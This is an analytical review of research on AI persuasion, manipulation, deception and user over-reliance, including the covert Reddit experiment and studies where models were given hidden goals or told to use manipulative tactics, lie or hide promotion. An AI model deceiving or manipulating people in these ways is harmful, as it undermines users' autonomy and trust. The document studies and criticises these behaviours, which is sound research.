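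To make the comparison fairer, the researchers checked that the result did not depend on how quickly the AI replied, and they compared its success rate with those of individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. Personalised AI did better than 99% of these users, and better than 98% of a group of experienced users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. Comparing the AI with these users addresses the problem of careless commenters, but not the missing posts or the choice of topics.

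A delta also doesn't show that the AI changed a mind that would otherwise have stayed the same. If the AI earns deltas on 18 posts out of 100, but 12 of those posters would have awarded one to a person had the AI not been there, it has persuaded only six more people. To measure this, the researchers could have left a random half of the posts alone and compared how many posters in each half awarded any delta. A delta is also only a polite public acknowledgement, and any change of mind behind it may not last.

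The comparison among the AI replies was at least randomised, but it did not show that the most intrusive part of the experiment, profiling people without their knowledge, made the AI more persuasive. Personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones. Assuming groups of equal size, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 7 points worse to 10 points better.

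### Was there another way to find out?

The researchers' best argument is about external validity. Earlier experiments mostly used paid volunteers who knew they were being observed, and who may argue, concede or pay attention differently than they would in an ordinary conversation. The researchers wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary" to learn how people respond to a propagandist, who would not ask for consent. They added that members of this forum ask to hear arguments against their views.

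The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without needing to experiment on anyone. That method is more ethical, but it answers a different question, because the people who wrote those posts never saw the AI's replies.

In The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney points out that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most people. If so, the secret experiment added little. It might have shown whether the laboratory result held in ordinary life, but it lacked the sound human comparison needed to settle that. Dominique Sprumont, who presides over a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics". A weak design makes any risk to participants harder to justify, because it reduces what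 anyone can learn from the study.

Other critics denied that the risk was minimal. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities and thinks the members' reaction is evidence of harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum as a whole, because its members have to believe they are arguing with people and may now doubt it.

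Consent forms are poorly suited to that kind of harm, because other members would have read and answered the invented stories even if every author had agreed to take part. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may need to require consulting the community, disclosing AI authorship and banning false identities. Disclosing AI authorship would make a study of secret persuasion impossible, but consulting the community and banning false identities would not. The generic replies did not need a profile of the reader, and the research question could have been studied without a bot claiming that it had been raped.

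The moderators say they would have refused if the researchers had asked. They also told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first, so they would have been objecting to this study, not to research in general. Another community might have said yes. Researchers could also recruit people who agree that, at some point in the next six months, an AI using a false name might try to persuade them of something online. Many of them would have stopped watching for it by the time it happened. The researchers would still need a platform's cooperation and would have to take some care with the other people in the conversation, and the volunteers would not be typical. But the study would be much closer to real life than a paid chat, and everyone the researchers set out to deceive would have agreed to it.

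## What can paid volunteers show about AI persuasion?

Unlike the Zurich team, most researchers who study AI persuasion recruit and pay people who agree to take part. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes one of the largest such studies. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers recruited 76,977 British adults and tested how well 19 language models could persuade them on 707 political issues.

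### From the first rating to the follow-up

The study followed the usual steps:

1. Participants rate how far they agree with a political statement, from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns them to a treatment group or a control group.
3. The treatment group chats with a model that has instructions to argue for a set position. The control group has no persuasive conversation.
4. Everyone rates the statement again.
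5. Weeks later, the researchers invite some participants back and ask for another rating.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings after the conversation. The first rating makes the estimate more precise, because researchers can compare people who started with similar views. It also shows who opposed the statement at the start. But people who rate a statement, hear arguments for it and then rate it again can easily guess what the study is about.

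These studies are large because the differences that interest researchers are small. For 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in points, and s is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of final ratings among people who began with the same view. If s is 20, detecting an 8-point effect takes about 100 people per group, but detecting a 1-point difference between two ways of persuading takes about 6,300 per group.

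The average effect across the study's conditions was 9.4 points, which could mean that everyone moved about 9 points, or that 15% of people moved about 60 points and the rest didn't move. It doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides, because someone who goes from 20 to 29 still disagrees, while someone who goes from 46 to 55 now agrees.

Some researchers therefore also report how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale, from opposing a policy to supporting it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that 48% of people who began opposed to a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The comparison group is important because some people with weak views will cross the midpoint when asked a second time, even if nothing has persuaded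 them.

### What made the models more persuasive

The British study compared many ways of making a model more persuasive. The table shows the main gains, in points added to the model's existing effect.

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
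| Instructions to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Personalisation, which people often fear most, added the least to persuasion. A model's size mattered less than its later training. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, then used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models would therefore not stop a determined propagandist with a modest budget.

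Greater persuasion often came with less accuracy. Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and its scores agreed well with professional fact-checkers' scores. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, where the estimated effect was 15.9 points, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

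The falsehoods themselves may not have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, true or false, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The researchers randomised the instructions but not the number of claims, so this association is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the gains in the table.

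Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the British study's instructions to argue with information and found that they did not make models more persuasive overall. With GPT-4.1, the instructions reduced the effect from 17 to 13 percentage points, measured by the share of people who took the model's side rather than by points on a scale. A prompt that works on one model may therefore backfire on another, and a safety test that tries only one prompt could underestimate how persuasive a model can be.

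### Adverts, debaters and fundraisers

Chen, Kalla and Le recruited 19,145 people for two experiments comparing chatbots with an existing form of campaigning, the video advert. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, a chatbot raised support by 20 percentage points and a campaign video by 14. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The result shows that a chat persuades more than an advert once someone has agreed to chat, but it doesn't show that AI persuades more per minute.

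Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave human persuaders a better chance. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they had 6,923 people in Britain talk by text with either an AI or a person, without telling them which. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional fundraisers by 5.9. None of the 275 individual persuaders had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

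The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The researchers assigned this limit at random, so the result supports the importance of quantity more strongly than the British study's count of claims does. It still can't show whether the extra facts, the length or the speed made the difference.

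### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Those experiments measured persuasion of any kind, while Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined manipulation in particular. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

In each study, about a third of participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to the same model with the same kind of goal, but it was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. The rest read one-sided information cards. The conversations lasted at least five turns and were about a policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements.

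The team distinguished between two things that a safety test might measure: propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is whether people change their beliefs or behaviour.

The study measured efficacy through two changes in belief and two kinds of behaviour. People who began neutral or on the model's side counted as strengthening their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. For people who began on the other side, the measure was whether they crossed the midpoint. The first kind of behaviour was an action that cost nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. The second was a decision about a small bonus, which participants could donate, invest or give up for a trial of the supplement. They believed these choices were real.

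The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. The three numbers in each cell are for the model told to manipulate, the model given only a goal, and the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their belief | 56 / 55 / 47 | 49 / 42 / 17 | 59 / 50 / 58 |
| Changed sides | 49 / 46 / 31 | 65 / 62 / 35 | 55 / 41 / 46 |
| Took the free action | 40 / 39 / 34 | 20 / 19 / 17 | 21 / 21 / 20 |
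| Committed money | 15 / 15 / 12 | 62 / 60 / 52 | 11 / 10 / 10 |

In public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs and won petition signatures more often than the cards did, but the difference in donations was not significant. In finance, both versions changed beliefs and led more people to invest their bonus, but did not lead more people to ask for an adviser. In health, the model told to manipulate got more people to change sides than the cards did, while the model given only a goal strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards. Neither version significantly affected what people did about their health.

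Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which can make effects sound larger than they are. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, the odds of strengthened beliefs were 4.76 times as high with the model told to manipulate as with the cards, but the percentage of people whose beliefs strengthened was only about 2.9 times as high (49% against 17%).

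These results also don't show that manipulation caused the changes. A person who invests more after hearing a sound argument counts towards efficacy just as much as one who gives in to pressure. The model told not to deceive was often about as effective as the one told to manipulate, so ordinary persuasion may explain much of the effect.

### Do manipulative tactics work?

To measure propensity, the team had another language model search the replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and unfairly blaming another group. In the policy conversations, at least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. The first model manipulated more than three times as often, but its results on belief and behaviour were almost the same.

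Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers need to measure propensity and efficacy separately, but the evidence that the two don't rise together comes mainly from one subject. The team counted tactics only in policy conversations, where it had checked the labelling model. In health conversations, telling the model to manipulate raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%, and more frequent tactics could be part of the reason.

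Individual tactics gave mixed results too. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources of information. But the team did not assign tactics at random, and a model may appeal to fear or guilt because someone is already resisting. The labels for tactics are also uncertain, because the model that assigned them was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones.

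Akbulut and colleagues consider a tactic harmful even if it changes nobody's mind, because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide. On that view, a high propensity score is a problem even when the efficacy score is low.

### Differences between subjects and countries

AI looked most effective in finance and least effective in health, partly because the cards it was compared with were more persuasive in health. The health cards, which imitated reviews from other users, strengthened the beliefs of 58% of eligible participants, compared with 17% for the finance cards. This left the model much less room to do better in health. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. A company that tested manipulation only in health could wrongly conclude that its model was harmless elsewhere.

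The clearest differences were between India and the other two countries. Indian participants' outcomes differed significantly from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed significantly from each other in five of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to take the free action or commit money, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

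These tests pooled the experimental conditions, so they compare how often people in each country changed their minds or acted, not how much the AI added. If Indian participants were generally more willing to sign petitions, they would have signed more after reading cards as well. To find out whether people in one country are easier for AI to manipulate, researchers would have to compare the difference between the AI and card conditions across countries. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a finding from Britain or America holds in India.

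### Would people listen if nobody paid them?

People in a persuasion experiment have agreed to give it their attention. In the British study, participants could leave after two turns and still get their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven turns, or about nine minutes. This suggests that many found the conversation interesting, but unlike most voters, they had already chosen to take part in a paid study.

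Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate receiving a message from accepting it. They added a real-world simulation exercise to their survey experiments to compare the cost of persuading voters by chatbot and by ordinary campaigning. They concluded that campaigners could reach large numbers of people much more easily by traditional means, and that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democracy. An essay, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, likewise argues that researchers concentrate too much on the effect per person. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

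average effect on the population = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

If a chatbot moves people 10 points but only 1% of voters talk to it, the average voter moves 0.1 points. An advert that moves people 1 point and reaches 40% of voters has four times the total effect. The danger could therefore grow without any improvement in the models, if chatbots reached more voters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, sometimes to talk about politics, and that campaigns have reportedly begun using AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

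### Do people act on their new opinions?

Moving a slider commits participants to nothing, so some researchers ask them to take a real action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign one of eight genuine petitions. A signature counted only if the participant visited another website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

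Choices about money give similar evidence. In the contest with professional fundraisers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the fundraisers raised it by about 7p. So AI can change what people do as well as the opinions they state, at least when little money is at stake. As with the small bonuses in Google DeepMind's studies, we can infer little from this about larger sacrifices.

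The petition experiments also cast doubt on using changes in opinion to predict changes in behaviour. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Both estimates are imprecise because they use so few points. A 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

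The comparison of strategies is more convincing. Of the eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the least effective at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. One explanation is that persuading and mobilising work on different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who already did. A test that measures only changes in opinion would miss an AI that gets existing supporters to act.

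### Are participants just being agreeable?

People who guess what an experiment is about may give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. How much this matters depends on the comparison. If the control group chats about something neutral, only the treatment group has a reason to report a change of mind, so a demand effect could inflate the measured persuasion. If one group talks to an AI and the other to a human debater, both groups have much the same reason to report a change, so most of the bias should cancel out. The finding that AI is more persuasive than debaters is therefore less vulnerable to this bias than the estimated size of either effect.

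Google DeepMind's one-sided cards offer similar protection. Its cover stories also made the purpose harder to guess.

Participants who know they are facing a persuader may also resist. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which randomly chosen people received a general warning before talking to a persuasive AI. In one experiment, a third group also learned the model's specific motives. As the title indicates, a warning gave some protection. If participants guess a study's aim, the measured effect could therefore be too small as well as too large.

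Follow-ups test whether people have really changed their minds, since someone who was only being polite has little reason to keep it up for months. In the British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked 2,782 people for their opinions again five to ten months after the conversation.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
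|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

They argue that effects that last for months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it hardly applies to the other 11. Those could be real changes of mind that faded, or answers that never reflected one. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when people received a new £1 bonus.

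Even a 2-point shift could matter in a close election if it lasted and reached enough voters. But most people who use chatbots come back to them, which might sustain or strengthen the effect, and they also hear opposing arguments, which might cancel it. An experiment with one conversation and one persuader can't show which is more likely.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI originally listed persuasion as one of four risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. It removed the category in April 2025. By then, its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

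OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not meet its revised criteria. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

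The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion had not even become a "research category", OpenAI's label for possible severe risks that it does not yet understand well enough to track. Another critic, Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

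Experiments with paid volunteers can't settle this dispute. They measure points on a scale and donations of up to £1, and nobody knows how to convert those into deaths or billions of dollars. Even if the measured effects were much larger, OpenAI's criteria would make persuasion hard to include, because its harm is likely to be gradual and spread across many people. A manipulated election could do great damage without immediate deaths or a clear financial cost. Google DeepMind chose to keep testing and reported results from its manipulation studies in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro.

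## How are deception and misplaced trust measured in people?

Because an AI can persuade people without lying to them, and its lies don't always deceive anyone, research on deception has to address two separate questions. The first is whether a model says false things on purpose. The second is whether people are deceived, and only this one needs participants.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo and Yoo (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell whether the model was arguing deceptively for a wrong answer to a factual question. The probes were right more than 90% of the time on the best models and no better than chance on the smallest. Such a probe might help a developer catch a model lying, but it can't show whether a reader would have believed the lie.

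In experiments with people, researchers usually instruct the model to deceive. The results therefore measure how many people a deceptive model would fool, but not how often a model would try to deceive people without being told to. The risk depends on both. If a model lies in one conversation in 1,000 and half the people it lies to believe it, it fools someone in one conversation in 2,000.

Early tests with people often measured influence instead of deception. For example, in Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities, Phuong and colleagues tested whether a model could get people to donate money to charity. But people may donate because they heard good reasons to, so a donation doesn't show that they were deceived. To find out whether people believe something false after talking to a model, researchers need questions with known answers.

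### Can people resist an AI that keeps being wrong?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used 30 such questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants answered them all and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

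The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the main measure was how many people switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they felt unsure about, 95% of those whose adviser had been right four times switched answers, compared with 61% of those whose adviser had been wrong four times. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the adviser's record made almost no difference, with figures of 90% and 89%.

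People who are unsure change their minds easily, and about 40% would have switched by chance. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. The fifth question was now one the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants had a conversation, while others saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

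| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, almost half the people who talked to an adviser that had always been wrong let it talk them out of something they knew. The gap between 48% and 38% could be due to chance. The 67% result came from participants who had seen the adviser get four answers right, so it was reasonable for them to follow it a fifth time. Their result shows how much an AI could gain by being honest until it had a reason to lie.

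The students had agreed not to look anything up, and the researchers had chosen questions that people usually find difficult, so the experiment resembles asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject more than asking it about one's own job. Some knowledge seems to help. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, which was about a question people felt confident on, 84% of those who disagreed with the adviser switched when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they were unsure about, correct advice had no such advantage. An MIT Media Lab experiment in which nearly 600 people judged news headlines found that deceptive reasoning from an AI could be more persuasive than accurate reasoning.

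People are also bad at telling a mistaken AI from a dishonest one. In a study by Jones and colleagues, students who got feedback noticed that the always-wrong AI adviser was unreliable, but they rated honest error and instructions to mislead as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). A user who blames honest error may keep trusting the AI on other subjects.

### Influence that people do not notice

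Another way to measure deception is to ask people whether they noticed it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
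|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22% | 3% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 41% | 10% |

The detection score is the share of the books people named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The score probably understates what people knew, because participants who had read a warning and seen the labels still scored only 35%, perhaps because they did not think of a labelled advert as bias. In the last row, the chatbot that hid its aim was harder to detect but sold fewer sponsored books.

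Salvi and colleagues gave participants the choice to swap their book for $1, once before the debriefing and once after it. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points after participants learned what the persuasive chatbots had been doing. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it, so many of them may not have felt cheated.

Direct questions about deception can create the suspicion they are meant to measure. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. Before revealing that the AI had a hidden incentive, the researchers asked participants to say in their own words what it had been trying to achieve. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), the researchers did not ask about motives. In conversations about money, 13% of people with one manipulative AI and 29% of those with another still mentioned an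 ulterior motive, while none of those with a neutral AI did. These percentages are minimums, because some people may have had suspicions that they did not write down. Large majorities called both manipulative versions helpful.

Noticing manipulation and resisting it may also be different skills, so *AI Watchdog* (2026) measures them separately. Participants read 28 messages from an assistant, 10 of which used scripted manipulative tactics. They could flag any message, and the researchers recorded whether participants made the choices the assistant was steering them towards. Flags show how well people notice manipulation only if researchers also count false alarms, since someone who flagged all 28 messages would catch every tactic.

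The game in *RogueAI* deals with false alarms by telling players that exactly one of the two AI agents may deceive them. Visitors to an Italian science festival identified the deceptive agent in 56.6% of 415 completed games, only a little better than guessing. Asking more questions did not clearly help. Yet the deceptive agent had a recognisable style, hedging more and answering with a question three times as often as the other agent. A simple statistical model that used only such features was right 75.6% of the time. The comparison favours the model, because it was trained on hundreds of games with known outcomes, while the players had no training. A fairer test would let people practise first, which would also show whether they can learn to spot the signs.

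### How good results can hide over-reliance

Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accuracy alone can't show whether people do this, yet *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that some studies measure only whether a person and an AI together do better than the person alone.

In this invented example, Anna and Ben each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right 80 times.

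| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 80 of 80 | 65 of 80 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 80 | 80 |
| "How much do you trust this AI?" (1 to 7) | 5 | 5 |

Their accuracy and their trust ratings are identical, but Anna accepts everything while Ben catches three-quarters of the AI's errors. The difference matters as soon as the AI gets worse. A person's accuracy is:

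accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × r

Here a is how often the AI is right, f is the share of correct advice the person follows, and r is the share of wrong advice the person rejects. If the AI is right only half the time on unfamiliar cases, Anna's accuracy drops to 50%, while Ben's drops only to 78%. If someone tampers with the AI so that it is always wrong, Anna gets nothing right, while Ben still gets 75% right.

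Questionnaires can also make people seem less deceived than they are. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, where nobody got feedback, people rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), but they followed both equally often. A researcher with only the ratings might conclude that people had begun to recognize the bad advice.

### Experiments that count both errors

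*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which a feature that looked helpful increased both accuracy and over-reliance. Its 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation.

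The extra information raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. People followed correct advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). They became more likely to agree with the AI, but no better at judging whether it was right. The gain therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept following and rejecting advice at the same rates, the formula implies that the extra information would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point with an AI that was right half the time. Accuracy would fall if the AI were right less than about 47% of the time.

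The separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not. Participants would still have done better by always following the AI, which was right 75% of the time, than they did by using their own judgement. They rejected correct advice in about 21% of all decisions and followed wrong advice in about 15%, so under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance.

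An experiment that records people's answers only after they see an AI's advice can't separate those who followed the AI from those who would have reached the same answer alone. Collecting an answer before the advice solves this. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions first unaided and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor had been wrong and the model was right, the doctor adopted the model's answer 64% of the time. When the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor gave up the correct answer 35% of the time.

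Doctors were more likely to accept the model's answer when it came with a supporting citation, whether the answer was right or wrong. With a citation, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time instead of 92%. Answers with citations may have differed in other ways too, so the citations may not explain the whole change. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. Developers who add citations or explanations as a safety feature should therefore check that users still catch errors.

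### Trust and dependence over a month

These experiments last minutes or hours, but many people talk to the same chatbot every day. Researchers worry that such users could withdraw from other people or become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, for example by feeling distress when they can't reach it.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first large trials of these effects, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked the 981 people in the final sample to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation.

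The differences between the groups were small. Emotional dependence, scored from 1 to 5, was lower with voice than with text (regression coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one). Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness (0.03 on a 1-to-4 scale) but less dependence (−0.06) than free conversations. The team first measured dependence after a week of use, so they could have missed an early change.

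In the trial by Fang and colleagues, heavy users were lonelier and more dependent and spent less time with other people. Participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have chatted more. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the fall.

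*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute that tested one possible cause of dependence. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to one that actively sought a relationship with the user. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version each, every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

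On scales from 0 to 100, people who used the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness at parting from the AI than people who used the colder ones, and 6 points more interest in future AI companionship. People liked the warmer versions better at first, but those versions' lead in ratings of how engaging they were shrank from 11 points to 4 over the month. The study detected no difference in emotional or social health. The confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which makes a large average effect over four weeks unlikely, though a few people could still have suffered serious harm.

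Kirk and colleagues measured behavior as well as self-reports by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, and 44% did. In a separate study, 1,506 people talked to the AI only once and came back a month later. They were about half as likely to say goodbye as the people in the first study, and the relationship-seeking versions had not changed their interest in AI companionship. A study with a single conversation would therefore have missed the effect on that interest. But the team did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the different results.

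### Adding a chatbot or taking it away

To learn whether chatbots affect people, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily conversation with a companion chatbot to daily word games over three weeks. It found no significant effect on loneliness or social health, although the chatbot users reported more desire for social contact after one and two weeks. Assigning people a chatbot can test its effects on new users, but it can't show how years of use have affected existing users.

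In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked more than 30 AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for two weeks in one group and a single day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. That group also reported seeing more people in person. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help.

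This doesn't contradict the slight fall in loneliness among chatbot users in the OpenAI and MIT trial, because that trial had nothing to compare the fall with. The evidence from Zhao and colleagues is stronger on this point, but participants knew they had given up AI and may have made an effort to see friends as a result. They had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out the people most attached to it.

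Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Only 442 people were still responding, 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the other. If the people who dropped out differed between the groups, for instance because those who found the break hardest left, dropout could explain part of the apparent lasting benefit. This final survey came 35 days into the study, and none of these trials followed people for longer.

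### Why these outcomes are so hard to study

A deception experiment works only while the participants don't know about the deception. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) shows how this restricts a study's design. Its participants talked to a chatbot that could receive their heart rate and pupil size, first without knowing this and then after being told. The researchers could not reverse the order for half the participants, as they normally would, because people who have been told can't become unaware again. Any difference between the earlier and later conversations could therefore come partly from practice or tiredness. Using different people for each condition avoids this problem but requires a larger sample.

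Dependence takes weeks or months to develop, so studying it requires long trials, and participants drop out of long trials. To study deception over the same period, researchers would also have to leave participants with false beliefs for weeks before correcting them, which is harder to justify to an ethics board than deceiving them for ten minutes.

People's responses change with experience, so a result from 2025 may overstate or understate how people respond now. Participants in the feedback experiments stopped trusting a bad adviser within a few questions, and people in the month-long trial tired of a chatbot's warmth. Experience can also make effects larger. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people whose ChatGPT accounts were older.

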